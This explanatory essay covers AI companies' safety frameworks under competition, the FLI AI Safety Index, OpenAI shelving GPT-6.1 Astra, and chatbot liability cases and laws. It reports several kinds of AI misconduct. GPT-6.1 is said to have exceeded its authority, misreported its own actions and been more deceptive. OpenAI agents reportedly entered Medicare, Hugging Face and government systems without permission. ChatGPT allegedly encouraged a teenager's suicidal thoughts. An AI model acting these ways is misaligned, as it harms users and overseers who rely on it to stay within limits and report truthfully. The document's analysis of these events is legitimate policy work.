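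Suppose 100 criminals want an AI model to help them break into hospital networks. If every company has effective safeguards, none of them gets help. If a rival releases an unprotected model and 90 of them find it, OpenAI's safeguards can stop only the other ten. Suppose OpenAI then weakens its safeguards and its model helps eight of those ten. A third company's safeguards can then stop only the remaining two. Each company can say it added less risk than the one before, even though 98 of the 100 criminals now have help.

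The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether eight more criminals are a meaningful increase. Keeping safeguards stronger than the rival's is also a low bar if the rival has almost none. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework demands, allows or merely encourages, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. OpenAI does have to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should at least find out.

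Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the competitor clause and a change in how OpenAI handles persuasion. In 2023, OpenAI gave a highly persuasive model as its first example of one it would hold back until it had reduced the risk. Since 2025, it has handled persuasion outside the framework, through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. This change may matter more to ordinary users than the competitor clause, but OpenAI did not attribute it to competition.

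### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's May 2025 policy set out what the company would do if a model needed stronger protections, known as ASL-3, before the company could provide them. Anthropic could first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those fell short, it promised to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or to delete the model's trained parameters if it could not keep them secure. It would also pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

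Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version, which took effect in October 2024, six months before OpenAI added its clause.

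In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It still promises not to weaken its protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

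Anthropic makes no promise to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is also when delay would set it back most. Its second commitment depends on what it believes about its rivals, as firm A's choice does when it trusts B. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The new policy also added some protections. Anthropic promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, an assessment of its models' risks. Anthropic will also make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

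### Were competitors the reason?

Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Few companies have so openly cited competition as the reason for weakening a voluntary safety choice. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

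Anthropic's argument is about safety as well as sales. The company says that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it was preparing for a future conflict with its rivals.

But the old rules were becoming harder to follow. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, said the rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had decided that its latest model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling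 this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. If it had decided that the model could, it would have had to show that it had reduced certain risks to acceptable levels. The new policy removed that threshold and kept a higher one.

Karnofsky also argued that the most demanding level of security was not yet possible. A single owner of every AI company would have faced the same technical problem, but could have paused until it was solved without losing customers. Competition therefore made it much harder to pause as promised.

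Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, blames the companies for the race itself. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that they had spent years stalling regulation instead of pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism is less fair to Anthropic than to some of its rivals, since Anthropic endorsed California's law on safety frameworks. But Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic should lobby harder for a collective solution if the problem is collective.

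Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought honesty about this was better than a promise it would not keep. Anthropic also left its existing protections in place. Williams and Freund worry mainly that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added reporting. They also point out that a pause would have alarmed the public and governments in a way that a report admitting to high risk would not.

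Customers did not visibly punish the change. Within days Anthropic was in the news for refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department stopped using Claude. The Claude app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart. OpenAI had announced within hours a deal to supply models for classified networks, so the refusal may not have kept AI out of the military. But the public could easily understand the refusal, whereas few people read the release conditions in a 19-page policy.

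A company can also keep its framework unchanged but interpret it in its own favor. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later version of Grok scored 49%. OpenAI faced a similar dispute in February 2026 over whether its framework required extra safeguards for a coding model with High hacking capability. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous, and no outside body could settle the question before release.

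### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies to put pressure on their reputations. Seven outside experts assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. The final grades are averages of the experts' marks.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
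|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | B- |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | C- |
| **Z.ai** | D | D- | D- |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | D- |
| **xAI** | D | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F |
| **Mistral** | Not graded | F | F |

No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. They thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework because the Future of Life Institute asked for grades against an absolute standard. The grade therefore reflects how good the framework is now, and can hide that it used to be stronger.

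Readers can easily check the finding about pause promises against the companies' own documents, but the grades are more a matter of opinion because each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators. The institute keeps individual marks confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A panel that worried more about privacy or the concentration of power might have ranked the companies differently.

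Four of the companies did not answer the survey, and all four finished in the bottom five. Some of them probably lost marks for secrecy as well as for poor practice. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. The index mostly compares what companies publish and promise, rather than putting every model through the same tests.

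Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and cited the growing number that took part. That is some evidence of interest, but Tegmark heads the organisation that runs the index.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it does not cover OpenAI's announcement on 28 September that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than the previous version.

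A week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). This left the decision to restart with OpenAI, and outsiders had no agreed test for judging it.

The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1, an upgrade that could do harder tasks with less help. It said it would work on making its next models safer instead. But OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

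OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so customers got a newer model no more than two months after the planned date for GPT-6.1. A company can evidently shelve a finished model and still compete. It is unclear from the release date whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI had relaxed it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

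### Calls for a slowdown

In September, Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower AI development. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that the top companies were proposing more independent oversight, but that it was unclear whether they could achieve a slowdown soon. Neither Mills nor Beaumont describes an agreement on a common pause or timetable. By comparison, the carmakers' braking pledge had a numerical target, a deadline and yearly reports.

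However, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and investors would expect a steady supply of better models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that companies should stop devoting their vast computing power to improving models, which would force them to slow down regardless of what their leaders said.

Government pressure only partly explains OpenAI's restraint. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and holding back a faulty model may have helped the company's case. But Trump had said he would not slow AI down, so OpenAI had little reason to expect a federal rule requiring it to withhold the model. He did say that companies could be liable for unsafe products.

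The incidents of that summer are a better explanation. In June an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and in July its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without permission. GPT-6.1 also had trouble staying within its authority. OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend another break-in by a model that had already failed the company's own tests, especially after Altman had publicly called for caution.

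OpenAI's market position reduced the commercial disadvantage of the decision but did not eliminate it. Because Anthropic was gaining on it, OpenAI lacked the kind of secure lead that Anthropic's own policy sets as a condition for delay.

Caution also had a commercial benefit. Businesses that let an AI agent work on their software don't want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. They can notice these faults and switch to a competitor, so competition may have strengthened the case for holding GPT-6.1 back. A model that served its customers well but helped a few of them attack strangers would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

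## Liability and safety law for chatbots

OpenAI could decide for itself whether GPT-6.1 was good enough to release, but it has less freedom over how ChatGPT interacts with users, because families and state governments are suing the company and California has set minimum rules for companion chatbots. A company that wants to drop a safety protection now has to consider what a court might make it pay.

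### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The suit was the first of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. His parents want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

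Their main claim is that GPT-4o, the model he used, was a defective product. In California a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. This is strict liability, so the family would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They also claim negligence, which does require that proof.

One design choice they challenge is the change in ChatGPT's rules on self-harm. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI issued new rules telling it to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content, but still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

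Adam's family says OpenAI removed a safeguard to increase engagement, but they infer that motive largely from the timing and wording of the change. OpenAI may have had a good reason to replace the old rule, since "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to a teenager in despair. The family's argument about ending conversations is stronger. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but never stopped a chat, even though ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

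The complaint also alleges that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024 because he learned Google would present a new model the next day, and that he cut months of planned safety testing to one week. If the family can prove this, it will be some of the most direct evidence that competition weakened a protection in ChatGPT.

More testing time would not necessarily have saved Adam Raine. The team whose testing was "squeezed" assessed catastrophic risks, not conversations with distressed teenagers. OpenAI also seems to have tested GPT-4o's handling of self-harm with single questions, on which the model scored 100%. The score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it with longer exchanges, so another month of single-question tests might not have revealed the problem.

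OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, the company says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product, in a passage of the filing that Futurism quotes. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's original complaint quoted his chats selectively.

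OpenAI also invokes Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. That defence looks weaker here because a chatbot writes its own answers.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the next month and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. The lawsuit probably sped up these changes, but it can't explain all of OpenAI's improvements, because GPT-5, which OpenAI had tested on longer conversations, came out 19 days before the family sued.

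In February 2026 a California court grouped the Raine case with eleven others, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August and that Microsoft is also a defendant. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of them.

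### Is a chatbot a product?

Liability rules affect how likely an injured person is to win, which matters as much to a company as the size of the award. Suppose, with invented figures, that dropping a protection earns a company $20 million a year and leads to ten serious injuries. Half of the injured people sue, and winners get $10 million each. If a fifth of those who sue win, the company expects to pay $10 million and still gains by dropping the protection. If half win, it expects to pay $25 million and loses money by dropping it. The company breaks even if 40% win.

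OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its court filings. If the court agrees, the families will probably lose their strict liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was careless. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, it will fall under a well-developed body of law that some call "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

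Courts have disagreed about whether similar technology counts as a product. The National Law Review contrasts a California ruling that Facebook was more like a service with a federal court's decision to assess each feature of a platform separately. In the Garcia case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features. The parties settled before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind California's courts.

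The National Law Review also points out that nobody programs a chatbot's individual answers, so it may be hard to trace a harmful one to a design decision. This is a serious problem for a claim based on what a model happened to write. It matters less for much of the Raine complaint, which challenges design choices that engineers made: written instructions, a memory feature that was on by default and the absence of an automatic cut-off.

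### Florida and eight other states

In June 2026 Florida became the first of nine states to sue OpenAI over such harms, with claims that include negligence and product liability. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes ten counts and an attempt to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability would matter even to an executive whose company could easily afford the damages. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to model their suits on Florida's and lawmakers to use it as a list of things to ban.

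In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, reports that Uthmeier argued OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology. Such an order would do more than make dropping a protection more expensive, because OpenAI could not choose to pay and continue. But it would bind only OpenAI, so teenagers in Florida could still use a rival's chatbot.

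Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. The suits mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They also cite its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

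Lawsuits over broken safety promises make it more expensive to break them, but they may also lead AI companies to promise less, since a company can't be sued for missing a target it never published. The FTC's rules on cigarette advertising had this side effect when companies stopped publishing tar figures they might have had to defend.

Publishing poor test results carries a similar risk. OpenAI voluntarily published GPT-4o's lower score in longer conversations, and the Raine family now uses it against the company. In strict liability cases, though not in negligence cases, California courts also generally let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement as evidence that the earlier design was defective. Liggett feared this kind of risk when it kept its palladium cigarette off the market. OpenAI has kept changing ChatGPT anyway, perhaps because leaving a known fault in place would bring more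 lawsuits.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective chatbot will not have to prove that its maker was careless, and will be able to claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

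The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. In the invented example, rules like these could raise the share of successful claims from a fifth towards a half.

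A maker stays responsible for its software after release, as long as it controls the updates. It can be liable for an update that makes a chatbot dangerous, or for failing to supply a needed safety update. This rule suits chatbots because updates can change their behavior long after release. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, for example, was an update to a model nearly a year old.

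Companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude this liability. A court can still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so OpenAI could still argue misuse. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

Each member country has to write the directive into its own law, so the rules may start late in some places. Products already on the market remain under the old rules, though a substantial update can count as a new product. The first judgments are probably years away.

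### California's SB 243

SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. They must also adopt and publish a protocol that prevents content about suicide and self-harm and refers users to crisis services. When operators know a user is a minor, they must provide break reminders every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

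Competitors have to meet the same standard, but the duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, so a company has an incentive not to look closely at its users' ages. A weak protocol could also comply. ChatGPT was already referring people to crisis services when Adam Raine used it.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. If 30,000 people could each claim $1,000, the company would owe $30 million, even if none of them proved a large loss. There seems to be no reported judgment under the act yet, so its deterrent effect is largely untested. Courts will have to decide what counts as an injury when someone has missed a reminder.

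From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The number will be hard to interpret, because a high count may mean that a chatbot recognises distress well or that many of its users are in distress and keep talking to it.

The federal government has challenged state AI laws but does not appear to have displaced this one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and it exempted child safety from the national legislation it called for. By May 2026 the department and xAI were both challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). That law mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a federal victory might not affect rules on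 companion chatbots.

### State disclosure laws

Three states require the largest AI developers to publish safety information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newer laws.

| | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
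| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

These laws make it harder for a company to weaken its framework quietly, but they do little for someone choosing a chatbot for a teenager. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A chatbot that worsens one user's depression falls outside that definition, even if the same thing happens separately to thousands of others.

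None of the three laws gives parents a score for comparing how chatbots handle self-harm in long conversations. The drop in GPT-4o's score from 100% to 73.5% shows why such a score would be useful and why the choice of test would matter. Companies would also train their models to do well on the test, much as carmakers strengthened the side of the car that IIHS tested.

### Have these laws changed chatbots?

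No published study seems to have measured how liability or SB 243 affects chatbot design. The evidence is mostly about timing. OpenAI added parental controls after the Raine suit, and Character.AI added safeguards around the time of the Garcia suit. But both companies also faced bad publicity and threats of new rules from politicians at the time, so the effect of the lawsuits is hard to isolate. A study could measure the effect of a law by running the same long test conversations before and after it comes into force, and comparing companies it covers with companies it doesn't.

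### Objections to liability

It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death. The Raine complaint quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. A product with hundreds of millions of users would have many such cases even if it harmed no one and saved lives. Chat logs help because they record what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot show what the person would have done without it.

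Liability is most needed when the victims never used the chatbot, but such cases are also among the hardest to win. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier wants a law imposing fines, payments to victims and outside monitors when chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

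Small companies may be unable to pay damages. Character.AI was losing millions of dollars a month before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and a company in that position has little more to lose from a large judgment. Plaintiffs can partly address this by suing wealthier partners, as they did when they named Google in the Garcia case and Microsoft in the California cases. Compulsory insurance would also help, because an insurer would charge more for a dangerous chatbot before anyone was hurt.

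Rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals, which have fewer lawyers and less money for compliance. The state disclosure laws partly avoid this by placing their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 243 has no exemption for smaller companies, but the reminders and crisis protocol it requires are cheap to build. Lawsuits are probably the greater burden for a start-up, since defending even one weak case can cost more than building the safeguard would have.

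Stricter rules might push users towards foreign apps or models they can run themselves. The EU directive lets people sue an importer or a local representative when the manufacturer is outside Europe, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a determined user can get around the rules. Most people are less determined. For example, a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework is unlikely to install a model on a home computer to avoid a break reminder. Users are more likely to move to small companion apps. SB 243 covers those that serve Californians, but someone still has to find and sue them.

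Finally, the threat of lawsuits could lead companies to block too much. A chatbot might end any conversation that mentions suicide, including one with a grieving friend or a student writing an essay. It might also cut off a person in crisis who was not willing to talk to anyone else. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed a less drastic remedy than a flat refusal. They wanted ChatGPT to state immediately that it was not human and could not provide the support the person needed, and to direct them to someone they trusted or a crisis line.

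There is some evidence that companies overblock, though sometimes only briefly. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. In the same message, less than two months after the Raines sued, he announced that the company would relax most of the restrictions. Choi and colleagues' condition for optimal liability allows for this kind of loss, since a company that receives only part of a product's benefit should not pay for all of its harm. Nobody has measured how many people chatbots help through a crisis, so courts and legislators can't yet calculate the right share.
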